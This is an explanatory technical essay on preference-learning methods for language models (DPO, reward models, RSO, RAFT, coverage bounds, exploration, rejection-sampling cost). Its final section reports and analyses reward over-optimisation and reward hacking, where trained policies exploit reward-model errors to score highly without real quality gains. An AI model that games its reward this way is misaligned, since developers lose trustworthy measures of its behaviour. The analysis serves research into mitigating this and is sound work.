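Shi, Song and colleagues varied the number of labels at a smaller scale, training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. As labels became scarcer, ordinary reward learning outperformed DPO's implied reward on both criteria. The test measured only the quality of the learned rewards, so it doesn't show whether training a policy on the better reward would produce a better policy.

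### When the advantage disappears

If the explanation is right, the benefit should vanish on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues constructed two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. A round of reward-model selection improved a DPO-trained policy by about one point at most. This result alone is not strong evidence, because two-word summaries may leave any method little room to improve.

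In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the words of a human-written one in the same order. A judge needs to know the human summary to score others, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Selection brought no improvement here either, although the policy had not reached the maximum, since an extra pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

The advantage also depends on where the labelled responses came from. When GPT-4o labelled pairs written by the fine-tuned starting model, one round of selection from that model only matched DPO. In that case, the reward model was relabelling the same kind of responses that DPO had already trained on. RSO's small lead in the later HH replication fits this pattern. Selection still helped when it started from the DPO-trained policy, whose responses were new.

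With unlimited labels, what matters is which rewards and policies the networks can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues compare DPO with exact optimisation of a learned reward:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the target policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Reward-model route at least as good | Either may win; equal if both models have the same limits |

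Their experimental results matched the table. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model beat an online version of DPO. When they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, DPO won. They suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO experiments.

RSO does not get the full advantage of the reward-model route, because it trains the policy with a loss like DPO's. Shi, Song and colleagues prove that when the policy is too limited, an online version of DPO can do worse than exact reward optimisation even with PILAF's sampling rule, so a good reward model and well-chosen pairs are not always enough.

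### What DPO and a reward model require of the data

A reward model can generalise only so far from the responses that people have compared. Researchers measure this limit by coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define two versions, both for comparisons of responses from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a number C such that

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

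for every policy π, prompt and response. Because π could put all its probability on one response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. For text, C is astronomical: a 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 already has a probability of about one in 10^15. Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

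They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy produces y1 and y2 half the time each and never produces y3, and labellers like y1 and y2 equally. The target policy is then the reference policy. A policy that gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% has the same DPO loss, because y3 never appears in the data. But its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so its value under the objective is minus infinity. Real language models give every text some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it can still be large.

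Exact optimisation of a learned reward avoids this because it includes the KL penalty for everything the policy generates. The optimised policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the learned reward minus this penalty. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, its average reward can be higher by at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. Local coverage within that divergence is sufficient, and the shortfall in the true objective is at most of order C_local·√e, where e is the reward model's average squared error on responses from the reference policy.

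Song and colleagues note that C_local can be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response can be up to e^20 (about 485 million) times as probable under the target policy as under the reference policy. The theorem shows that DPO's requirement is stronger, but not that ordinary datasets meet the weaker one.

These results apply only partly to RSO and RAFT. RSO's candidates all come from the reference policy, but its final loss, like DPO's, leaves the policy free to move probability onto responses outside the data. RAFT's fine-tuning loss does not, because any probability given to y3 lowers the probability of the responses in the training set. The theorem for the reward-model route also assumes that the KL-penalised objective is optimised exactly, which neither method does.

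Part of the benefit is available without a reward model. Song and colleagues' HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from fresh, unlabelled responses. On TL;DR, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both comparisons are averages of three runs. HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for PPO, so better control of the divergence probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and reward-model methods.

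### Guarantees for a linear reward

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives a more precise account of which comparisons matter. It describes each response by a vector φ(x,y) of d known features, with a length of at most 1. The reward is θ·φ(x,y), where the unknown weights θ have a length of at most B. The bounds also contain the constant

γ_BT = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

which is the information p(1 − p) in a label when the reward gap is B. It is unrelated to γ, the slope in RSO's loss.

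A comparison reveals something about θ only in the direction v = φ(x,y1) − φ(x,y2), in which the two responses differ. The analysis collects these directions in a matrix,

S = λI + sum of v·vᵀ over all comparisons,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that makes S invertible. The uncertainty about the reward in a direction u is then proportional to √(uᵀS⁻¹u).

Suppose one feature measures length and another accuracy, and λ = 1. In each of 10,000 comparisons, the responses differ by 0.5 in length and not at all in accuracy. The uncertainty for a change of one unit is 1/√2,501, or about 0.02, in length and 1 in accuracy. Another million comparisons of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty for accuracy.

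For a fixed dataset, the paper proves that the learned policy falls short of any chosen policy π by at most

2c·√(uᵀS⁻¹u), with c of order √((d + log(1/δ))/γ_BT² + λB²).

Here u is the average feature vector of π minus a fixed reference vector, usually the average for the reference policy, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The data therefore need to cover only the direction from the reference policy to a good policy. If n comparisons cover that direction well, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

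The guarantee applies to an algorithm that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the learned reward before optimising it. Without the penalty, the policy would tend towards responses whose rewards the model overestimates, which are most common where data are scarce. RSO and RAFT use the learned reward without this penalty, so the guarantee does not cover them.

The second main theorem concerns fresh human labels and needs no assumption about coverage. In each round, the main sampler is the target policy for the current reward estimate. A second sampler looks for responses that differ from the main sampler's in the most uncertain direction, but moves away only as far as the expected information justifies the KL cost. People compare one response from each. After about

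d²/(γ_BT²·ε²)

labels, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, at least one round has produced a policy whose objective value is within ε of the best possible.

With d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 260,000 labels, which is far too pessimistic for planning a labelling budget. The formula is more informative about how the number of labels scales. That number quadruples when the number of features doubles or ε halves, and it does not depend on the number of possible texts.

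The researchers see an advantage in reward modelling because the number of labels needed depends on the complexity of the reward rather than that of the language model. But their theorem considers only policies that are target policies for some linear reward, so policies and rewards have the same d parameters. In this setting, Shi, Song and colleagues find no difference in how many labels reward learning and DPO need. The theorem therefore supports exploration more than it supports training a separate reward model.

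Later work suggests that fewer labels may be enough. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists the d² result among those with no matching lower bound, so nobody has shown that so many labels are necessary. It also lists a bound of order C²/β² + 1/(βε), times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, for data with coverage constant C. Poor coverage then adds a fixed number of labels that doesn't grow as ε shrinks. The dependence on ε is better because, with the KL penalty, a small reward error lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of the error.

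### Best-of-K as the second sampler

The second sampler in the theorem requires a measure of uncertainty, which has no exact formula for neural networks. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* recommends best-of-K as a practical replacement. The main policy generates one response, and the other is the one that a reward model scores highest among K samples from the same policy. The two samplers then differ, but they stay close because best-of-K's KL divergence from the main policy is bounded.

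The theorem does not cover this replacement. Best-of-K favours responses that the reward model already scores highly, whereas the theoretical sampler favours responses whose scores are uncertain. If the reward model wrongly gives a good kind of response a low score, best-of-K will keep selecting against it.

The team tested it with K = 8 on a version of Mistral-7B, again with a reward model in place of human labellers. After two rounds of fresh labels, the policy outperformed both ordinary DPO and RAFT on AlpacaEval 2. After three, its length-corrected win rate was 24.2%. The uncorrected rate was 30.5%, so longer responses accounted for part of the apparent gain.

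The same HH study that compared RSO with DPO also included an experiment that kept the number of labels equal. It took the second response from the starting policy, a simpler option that the theory allows when the existing comparisons already cover good responses reasonably well.

| Method | Labels from the simulated human | Reward on HH prompts | Reward on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77,000 existing | 2.15 | 1.71 |
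| RSO | 77,000 existing | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| DPO with fresh labels, three rounds | 25,000 existing, 52,000 new | 2.67 | 2.46 |

On HH prompts, labelling the policy's own responses as it improved gained about five times as much over DPO as RSO did. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to DPO's by 42 to 13, with 45 ties. However, a multi-step version of RSO scored 2.59 with no fresh labels, so much of the gain may come from repeating the procedure. RSO's lead over DPO was larger on unfamiliar prompts (0.18) than on familiar ones (0.10), as one would expect if the reward model generalised better than the policy. The simulated labeller also supplied the final scores, as in the rest of that study.

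### Whether sampling from the current policy is enough

The simplest way to collect fresh labels is to compare responses from the current policy, with no deliberate exploration. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this often works. If the first batch of labels is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the target policy. The updated policy's responses then cover those of the target policy better, so the next batch of labels is more informative.

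They prove that with sufficiently large batches, the error of on-policy DPO shrinks by a constant factor per round. If a learner can use only n comparisons sampled from the starting policy, its KL divergence from the target policy is of order C/n in the worst case, where C grows exponentially with the distance between the starting and target policies. Even an ideal comparison provides limited information, so reaching a very small error still takes many labels. On-policy DPO needs fewer because its comparisons no longer all come from the starting policy, which has poor coverage.

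RSO and RAFT cannot save human labels this way, because their reward model stays fixed. Sampling from its improved policy gives RAFT better coverage for learning which responses the reward model scores highly, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

On-policy sampling can also fail if good responses are too rare at the start. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference policy gives the good one with probability e^(−1/β). The target policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, so it gives the good response about half the time. At β = 0.1, the reference policy gives it about once in 22,000 draws, and at β = 0.05, about once in 485 million. Until that response or a similar one appears in a comparison, no label can raise its probability.

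At β = 0.1, an RSO pool of 64 candidates would contain such a response only 0.3% of the time, but with a reward model, a developer could generate and score more candidates without collecting more human labels. This works only if the reward model correctly scores a response that no labeller has seen.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for preferences that need not follow Bradley–Terry. In one constructed case, an iterative method without deliberate exploration makes no real progress until it has on the order of e^(1/(4β)) samples. This is about 12 at β = 0.1 but about 72 billion at β = 0.01, so the result matters mainly when the KL penalty is very weak.

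Nan and colleagues describe one remedy, a 2025 method called Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). It compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It adds a term to the DPO loss to lower the probability of the sampled reference responses, so some of that probability must move to less familiar ones. This form of optimism removes the exponential dependence on 1/β under Bradley–Terry. Nan and colleagues extend deliberate exploration to general preferences by searching for opponents that expose poorly explored responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their practical version outperformed the existing methods they tested using the same amount of compute.

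Whether such additions are worthwhile depends on β. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) compares an explicit exploration bonus with greedy sampling, which uses the policy that looks best so far. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong, and the bonus does when it is weak. This is because a strong penalty itself keeps the policy varied. The guarantees are upper bounds, so the method with the better guarantee may not perform better in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that many bonuses are hard to estimate from the few labels available during training, and builds one from all past comparisons instead.

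The largest measured saving in labels came from combining a reward model, fresh labels and exploration. In the Google DeepMind experiment that matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Several small networks on top of the reward model estimated its uncertainty. For every 64 labelled prompts, the policy also trained on 64 prompts without human labels, using the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of 16 for each prompt.

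The team also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version improved on ordinary RLHF but fell well short of the online method with a reward model. They extrapolate that a million labels collected with their full method would match a billion collected the ordinary way, though their training set contained only 200,000 prompts, with one comparison each.

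## The cost of rejected responses, and ways to lower it

With a reward model, a developer can score any number of responses without new human labels, so computing time becomes the limit. For statistical rejection sampling, the computing time depends on the acceptance rate. If the sampler accepts one response in ten, the developer must generate 80 on average to get eight, and the policy never trains on the other 72.

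### How quickly the acceptance rate falls

The acceptance rate is the average of exp((r − r_max)/β) over the reference policy's responses. If nearly every response scores below the best one by the same gap, the rate is about exp(−gap/β). The table shows how many draws the sampler then needs per accepted response.

| | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
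| β = 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| β = 0.1 | 148 | 22,000 | 485 million |

Doubling the gap or halving β squares the expected number of draws per accepted response. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of how RSO can fail, with a gap of 1 and β = 0.1. The acceptance rate is then exp(−10), or about one in 22,000, so eight accepted responses would take about 176,000 candidates per prompt.

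That example is a worst case. The paper describes the gap as the distance between the average response and the best one, and exp(−gap/β) is the lowest possible acceptance rate for a given gap. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the best response is still 1 above the average, but the acceptance rate at β = 0.1 is 5%, so eight accepted responses take about 160 candidates. The acceptance rate depends mostly on how many responses score within about β of the best.

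Because RSO always selects eight responses from a pool of 64, a low acceptance rate worsens its approximation of the target policy rather than slowing it down. With evenly spread rewards, the first round accepts about four candidates, and later rounds select the rest from those that remain. The target policy's average reward in this case is 1.90, but even the top eight candidates would average only 1.86, so no selection rule could fully make up for the small pool.

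The problem is more serious when good responses are so rare that the pool almost always lacks them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* warns that training on the resulting poor approximations can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

### RSO's own account of its computing cost

Liu and colleagues report that generating and ranking responses took less than 10% of RSO's total training time. They generate responses only once per prompt, while training may pass over the data several times. They can also spread generation across many machines, because no response depends on another. The ranking model is fast because it reads both responses at once and outputs a single token.

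The 10% figure applies to a pool of 64 candidates per prompt. With 640, generation and ranking could take about as long as the rest of training, and with 176,000 they could take 300 times as long. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

Generation also takes much more compute in current reinforcement learning, where models write long solutions and need new ones after every few updates. *Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation often accounts for 80% of the training cost. RSO's rejected responses took little compute partly because they were short texts from a fixed model.

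### Reaching the target in several steps

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proposes multi-step RSO, which replaces one large jump with several small ones. It uses a series of intermediate targets, each proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β_i), with β_i falling at each step until it reaches the final β. In the example with a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the paper's rule gives 11 steps. If 1/β_i rises by the same amount each time, β_i takes the values 1.1, 0.55, 0.37 and so on down to 0.1.

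Each step has three parts:

1. Generate candidates from the current policy, which the previous step trained towards the target for β_(i−1).
2. Accept each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)·(1/β_i − 1/β_(i−1))).
3. Pair and label the accepted responses, and train the policy on them.

Since 1/β_i rises by 10/11 at each step, a response that scores 1 below the best passes a step with probability exp(−10/11), or 0.40. The paper sets the number of steps to gap/β, rounded down, plus one, which keeps this probability above 0.37.

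The 11 steps save candidates by generating new ones with an improved policy. At an acceptance rate of 0.40, eight accepted responses take about 20 candidates, so 11 steps take about 220 per prompt instead of 176,000. Passing the same candidates through 11 filters would save nothing, because the 11 acceptance rates of 0.40 multiply to the one-step rate of about one in 22,000.

In exchange, the developer has to train the policy 11 times instead of once, and the steps cannot run in parallel because each depends on the one before. Errors can also accumulate. The acceptance formula assumes that the current policy matches the previous target exactly, but a trained network will match it only roughly. If the policy has drifted towards long responses, for example, the next step inherits that drift, and an acceptance rule based only on rewards does not correct it.

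The experiments used β = 0.1, but the best multi-step model came from the third round, so the 11 steps are only an illustration. The comparison used the same simulated human labeller and 3-billion-parameter model as the earlier tests of RSO.

| Method | Reward on HH prompts | Win rate against DPO | Reward on unfamiliar prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.15 | – | 1.71 | 241 |
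| RSO | 2.25 | 54% | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 63% | 2.41 | 240 |

Multi-step RSO improved on DPO by about four times as much as ordinary RSO did, and its responses were no longer than DPO's. It also reached a higher reward than ordinary RSO at every level of divergence from the reference policy. GPT-4 preferred its responses to DPO's by 37 to 24 on 100 HH prompts and by 35 to 14 on 100 unfamiliar prompts. If the two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as the one on HH prompts would occur about an eighth of the time, and one as uneven as that on unfamiliar prompts less than 1% of the time.

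These results support repeating the procedure, but they do not show that better acceptance rates caused the gain. Multi-step RSO used several rounds of generation and training while ordinary RSO used one, and the extra training alone may have helped. A fairer test would give ordinary RSO the same total number of candidates and updates.

### Giving harder prompts more responses

Acceptance rates also differ between prompts. For mathematics problems with checkable answers, developers usually generate the same number of solutions to each problem and keep the correct ones. A problem the model solves 64% of the time then yields 16 times as many training examples as one it solves 4% of the time.

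Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, divide a fixed number of generations between prompts so that the training gradient varies as little as possible. They call the method GVM-RAFT. When answers are simply right or wrong, statistical rejection sampling accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one, so the acceptance rate for prompt i is the share of correct solutions, p_i. If the model generates n_i solutions to that prompt, the variance of the gradient estimate is at most the sum over all prompts of

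G_i²/(p_i·n_i),

where G_i is the typical size of the gradient from a correct solution. At the minimum, one more response must reduce the bound by the same amount for every prompt. This makes n_i proportional to G_i/√p_i.

The formula would spend heavily on problems that are far too hard or have a wrong answer on record. Yao and colleagues therefore add a correction. Out of a total budget of N, each prompt gets a share proportional to

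G_i/√(p_i + α/p_i^(b−1)),

with α = 0.001 and b = 2 in the experiments. If gradients are equally large, the share peaks at a success rate of about 3%, and a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets the same share as one that it solves 10% of the time.

Suppose there are two problems with success rates of 64% and 4%, equally large gradients and a budget of 100 solutions.

| Allocation | Easy problem: generated, correct | Hard problem: generated, correct | Variance bound |
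|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50, 32 | 50, 2 | 0.53 |
| Proportional to 1/√p | 20, 13 | 80, 3 | 0.39 |
| With the correction | 24, 15 | 76, 3 | 0.39 |

An equal split would need 136 solutions to reach the same bound of 0.39, so the unequal split saves about a quarter of the solutions in this example. If the hard problem's gradients were twice as large, the uncorrected formula would assign 89 of the 100 solutions to that problem.

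### What GVM-RAFT saves

Neither p_i nor G_i is known in advance, so the model first writes 8 to 32 trial solutions to each problem. The team uses these to estimate both quantities, then uses the resulting allocation for about ten updates. They compared the method with RAFT++, the variant of RAFT that corrects for changes in the model between generation and training. They also applied the allocation to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of responses per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

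| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 36.4% | 49.1% |
| GVM-RAFT++ | 39.6% | 49.1% |
| GRPO | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| GVM-GRPO | 40.4% | 49.9% |

The smaller model improved clearly, but the larger one hardly changed. Nearly half of GVM-RAFT++'s 3.2-point gain on the smaller model comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems.

Yao and colleagues report that the smaller model learned about twice as fast with a budget of 8 solutions per prompt and four times as fast with 32. They measured speed in updates, so these figures don't account for the trial solutions, which were as numerous as the main budget in both settings. If developers discard the trials after estimation, the method generates twice as many solutions per update. The twofold speed-up then doesn't reduce the total number of solutions generated, and the fourfold one halves it. When the team measured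 speed by the number of solutions sampled from the main budget, models with different budgets learned at nearly the same rate, so the team suggests small budgets.

### Sampling until there are enough successes

Allocations based on small trials can be wrong. In the two-problem example, the hard problem yields no correct solution in eight attempts 72% of the time. GVM-RAFT then estimates its success rate as zero and gives it no further attempts. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on GVM-RAFT, make this objection in *Reinforce-Ada*.

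Ordinary GRPO has a similar problem. If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the group contributes no gradient. Many such groups occur by chance because the sample is small. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 26.5% of the time with one attempt, but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

Xiong and colleagues change the objective from the average success rate to the average of its logarithm. This weights each prompt's gradient by 1/p, so harder problems count for more. One way to apply this weight is to generate solutions until one is correct, which takes 1/p attempts on average and doesn't require estimating p first. The easy problem in the example would take about 1.6 attempts and the hard one 25.

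The practical version generates solutions to each problem in rounds until it has enough correct ones. A balanced version also requires enough incorrect ones, which become rare late in training. In the experiments, each problem got at most 32 attempts, and the model trained on four of them, half correct and half incorrect where possible. Another version avoids rounds by estimating success rates from earlier passes over the data. Its initial estimate is nonzero, so it never drops a problem completely.

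| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Solutions generated per problem | Solutions used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 16 | 47.3% |
| Estimated success rates | About 8 | About 8 | 46.5% |
| Balanced stopping rule | About 8 to 10 | 4 | 47.6% |

The balanced rule did about as well as GRPO with 16 solutions, but it generated only slightly more than half as many solutions and trained on a quarter as many. The version with estimated success rates is the closest match to GRPO with eight solutions, and it gained only 0.4 points. With three other models, the balanced rule scored 1.1 to 1.3 points above GRPO with four solutions.

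It is less clear how much time the methods save. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an update took 102 seconds with GRPO at four solutions and 290 seconds with the balanced rule. Xiong and colleagues report that their methods reach a given reward in as few as half the updates, but if each update takes 2.8 times as long, even a run with half the updates would take 40% longer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an update took only 1.6 times as long, so half the updates would save about 20% of the time. Much of the delay comes from generating solutions in successive rounds, because each round lasts until its slowest solution is finished. The version with estimated success rates generated a similar number of solutions without successive rounds, and its updates took 128 seconds with the smaller model.

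These allocation rules do not carry over directly to preference learning. RAFT with a preference reward model keeps one of K responses for every prompt, so its acceptance rate is always 1/K. RSO's acceptance rate varies between prompts, but RSO generates 64 candidates for every prompt. A developer could instead generate more candidates for prompts where the first batch has a low acceptance rate, although the experiments above did not test this.

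### Setting the acceptance rate in advance

Another way to reduce waste is to accept a less exact result. Budgeted rejection sampling, which Verine and colleagues introduced in 2024, accepts a response with probability

min(1, π_target(y|x)/(λ·π_sampling(y|x))).

Exact rejection sampling needs λ to be at least as large as the highest ratio of the two probabilities. A smaller λ raises the acceptance rate, but the sampler then treats all responses with a ratio above λ alike. Chen and colleagues' *Jackpot* proves that exactly one λ achieves any chosen acceptance rate. Of all the rules with that acceptance rate, the rule with this λ gives accepted responses the distribution closest to the target, measured by KL(π_target‖π_accepted).

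In RSO's setting, the rule replaces r_max with a lower cutoff and always accepts responses above it. In the earlier example, four equally likely responses had rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and β was 0.5. A cutoff of 1.5 raises the acceptance rate from 38% to 60% but introduces a divergence of 0.12 from the target policy. Accepting every response would give a divergence of 0.50. Raising β to 1.38 in the acceptance test would also give a 60% acceptance rate, but with a divergence of 0.16.

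RSO does something similar when its pool lacks the best possible response. The cutoff then varies by chance from prompt to prompt, whereas a developer who uses budgeted sampling chooses it.

In *Jackpot*, Chen and colleagues instead use the rule to train a larger model with GRPO on mathematics solutions written by a smaller model, which needs less compute to generate them. The sampler accepts or rejects each token by comparing the two models' probabilities, and ignores the reward. Exact rejection would discard almost every token, because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and the ratio of the two probabilities is usually extreme for at least one rare token. The budgeted rule accepted over 90% of tokens in simulations. Training leaves out the rejected tokens but keeps the rest of the solution, so nothing has to be generated again. The method also reweights the accepted tokens and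 trains the small model to follow the larger one.

With Jackpot, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 82.7% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training on a 1.7-billion-parameter model's solutions, compared with 79.5% when it trained on its own solutions and 76.5% with a standard importance-weighting method. A 4-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its result from training on its own solutions. Jackpot offers little when the two models are already similar. When the solutions came from the trained model itself, run at reduced numerical precision, importance weighting alone scored 83.7% and Jackpot scored 81.3%.

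Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, avoid discarding samples altogether by putting a gradual acceptance weight inside the training loss.

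## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Sampling that uses less compute lets a developer select from more responses, but the selection is only as good as the learned reward. In reward over-optimisation, a policy's learned reward keeps rising after its true quality has stopped improving. Selection makes this more likely because it favours responses that the reward model scores too highly.

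### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a response's learned reward is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of eight responses then has a learned reward about 2.0 above the mean, but on average only half of that gain is true quality. The reward model has no overall bias, but a response is more likely to score highest if its error is positive.

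In this case, true quality still rises with K, at half the rate of the learned reward. It can fall when a few rare responses have errors much larger than the usual differences in quality. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of response:

- 89% are ordinary, with a true quality and a learned reward of 0.5.
- 10% are good, with both equal to 1.
- 1% have a serious flaw. Their true quality is 0, but their learned reward is 2.

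| K | Flawed response selected | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.880 | 0.726 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.071 | 0.774 |
| 32 | 28% | 1.263 | 0.713 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.474 | 0.525 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.924 | 0.076 |

At K = 64, best-of-K is worse than a single random response, although the learned reward has more than doubled. This reward model scores 99% of responses exactly right and correctly orders 90% of the pairs that differ in quality, so a standard accuracy test would give little warning.

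Repeated rounds make this worse because they act like a larger K. If the model imitated the selected responses perfectly at K = 8, flawed responses would make up 8% of its output after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three.

### The evidence from RSO

Liu and colleagues argue that keeping only the top-scoring responses relies too heavily on the reward model, and that β should be larger when the model is less reliable. They tested β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on TL;DR, with γ fixed at 0.05, and found the highest win rate with β at 0.5.

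However, the ranking model that selected the responses also measured these win rates. Over-optimisation should raise that model's score, so it doesn't readily explain why β = 0 and β = 0.05 did worse. A more likely cause is that a small β pairs closely matched responses, which are less useful for training. The sweep supports a moderate β, but testing the argument about unreliable rewards would require an independent judge.

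Better evidence of over-optimisation comes from the comparison of losses. These are the win rates for policies trained on RSO samples for TL;DR:

| Loss | Ranking model | Gold reward model | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC hinge | 93.4% | 84.4% | 69.3% |
| Normalised hinge | 92.8% | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Logistic | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% |

The AI judge ranks the three losses in the opposite order to the two reward models. Liu and colleagues describe the hinge-loss result as reward hacking, or exploiting a reward model's errors. The gold reward model, trained on the same human comparisons as the ranking model, did not reveal the problem.

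Selection is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement between the ranking model and the AI judge, because the disagreement was largest when the policy trained directly on human pairs, with no selection. In that setting, the hinge loss scored 2.6 points above the logistic loss according to the ranking model and 7.2 points below it according to the AI judge. The hinge loss leaves out the reference policy, so it does less to stop the policy from drifting. Adding the rejection step at β = 0.5 raised all three scores for every loss on both tasks.

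The evidence for reward hacking also depends on the AI judge alone, because the human raters did not assess the SLiC hinge loss. On HH, that loss came last on all three automatic measures, so they did not conflict.

### Ranking and inspection in RAFT

Dong and colleagues suggest that RAFT limits reward hacking because it uses only the order of the rewards and because developers can inspect the responses it keeps.

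Ranking limits the effect of extreme errors, but it gives no protection once a flawed response ranks first. In the example, best-of-K selects the flawed response equally often whether its learned reward is 2 or 200. By contrast, raising that reward from 2 to 3 multiplies the response's weight in the target policy by 7.4 at β = 0.5.

Inspecting the selected responses could help because selection concentrates the errors. In the example, a person who read 30 random responses from the reference policy would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one flawed response. With 30 responses kept by best-of-8, the chance would be 91%. Inspection works only if the reader can recognise the flaw, which may be hard when a fluent answer contains an invented fact. Dong and colleagues did not test how well inspection works.

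Their experiments show no sign of over-optimisation up to K = 32. At a temperature of 0.85, the final learned reward was 2.18 for K = 8, 2.25 for K = 16 and 2.33 for K = 32. In a separate check at a temperature of 1.0, GPT-4 preferred the K = 32 model to the K = 8 model by 48 to 37, with 15 ties, and the human vote also favoured K = 32. The check used only 100 prompts and no K above 32, so it can't show where quality would begin to fall.

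### When best-of-K starts to get worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a general account of this turning point by comparing best-of-K with any chosen policy π. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the reference policy π_ref, and let R be the range of the rewards. The coverage constant C is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π, so it is large if π often gives responses that π_ref rarely gives.

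Once K is large enough relative to C, best-of-K's true reward falls short of that of π by at most the order of

R·C·log(R/ε)/K + √(K·ε²).

The first term falls as K grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises because best-of-K can make a response up to K times as probable as it was under the reference policy. If the reward model is badly wrong about that response, the response's contribution to the average squared error can also grow K-fold.

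The best K balances the two terms and grows roughly as ε^(−2/3). If the reward model's error falls to an eighth, the best K roughly quadruples and the guaranteed shortfall falls to about a quarter, whereas the best possible method would reduce it to an eighth. The researchers also construct cases in which no value of K lets best-of-K improve on this slower rate, so the gap is not just due to a loose proof.

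Best-of-K achieves the better rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, if π never makes any response much more probable than the reference policy does. Even then, the developer has to choose K well, and the right K can differ between prompts.

### Rejection sampling with a pessimistic penalty

The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses from the reference policy. Its target distribution is proportional to

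π_ref(y|x)·max(0, r(x,y) − λ).

The weight now grows in proportion to the reward above a cutoff λ, whereas RSO's weight grows exponentially. The sampler works in three steps:

1. Draw a pool of responses from the reference policy and find the λ for which the weights (r − λ)/β, with negative ones set to zero, average 1.
2. Draw new responses and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible.
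3. Return the first accepted response. If the sampler rejects them all, return one extra draw without a test.

The χ² penalty is "pessimistic" because it discourages the policy from favoring responses that the reference policy rarely gives, where the reward model may be least accurate. The average reward error under a policy is at most about √((1 + D)·ε²), where D is the policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy, so the penalty limits the effect of reward model errors by limiting D.

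Setting β to about ε/√C gives a shortfall of order √(C·ε²), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however many responses the sampler draws. Quality that starts above the guaranteed level may still fall, but not below that level.

The method needs on the order of √C·R/ε responses to produce one answer, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is somewhat more than best-of-K needs with the best choice of K. Any method that achieves the optimal shortfall needs at least on the order of 1/ε responses.

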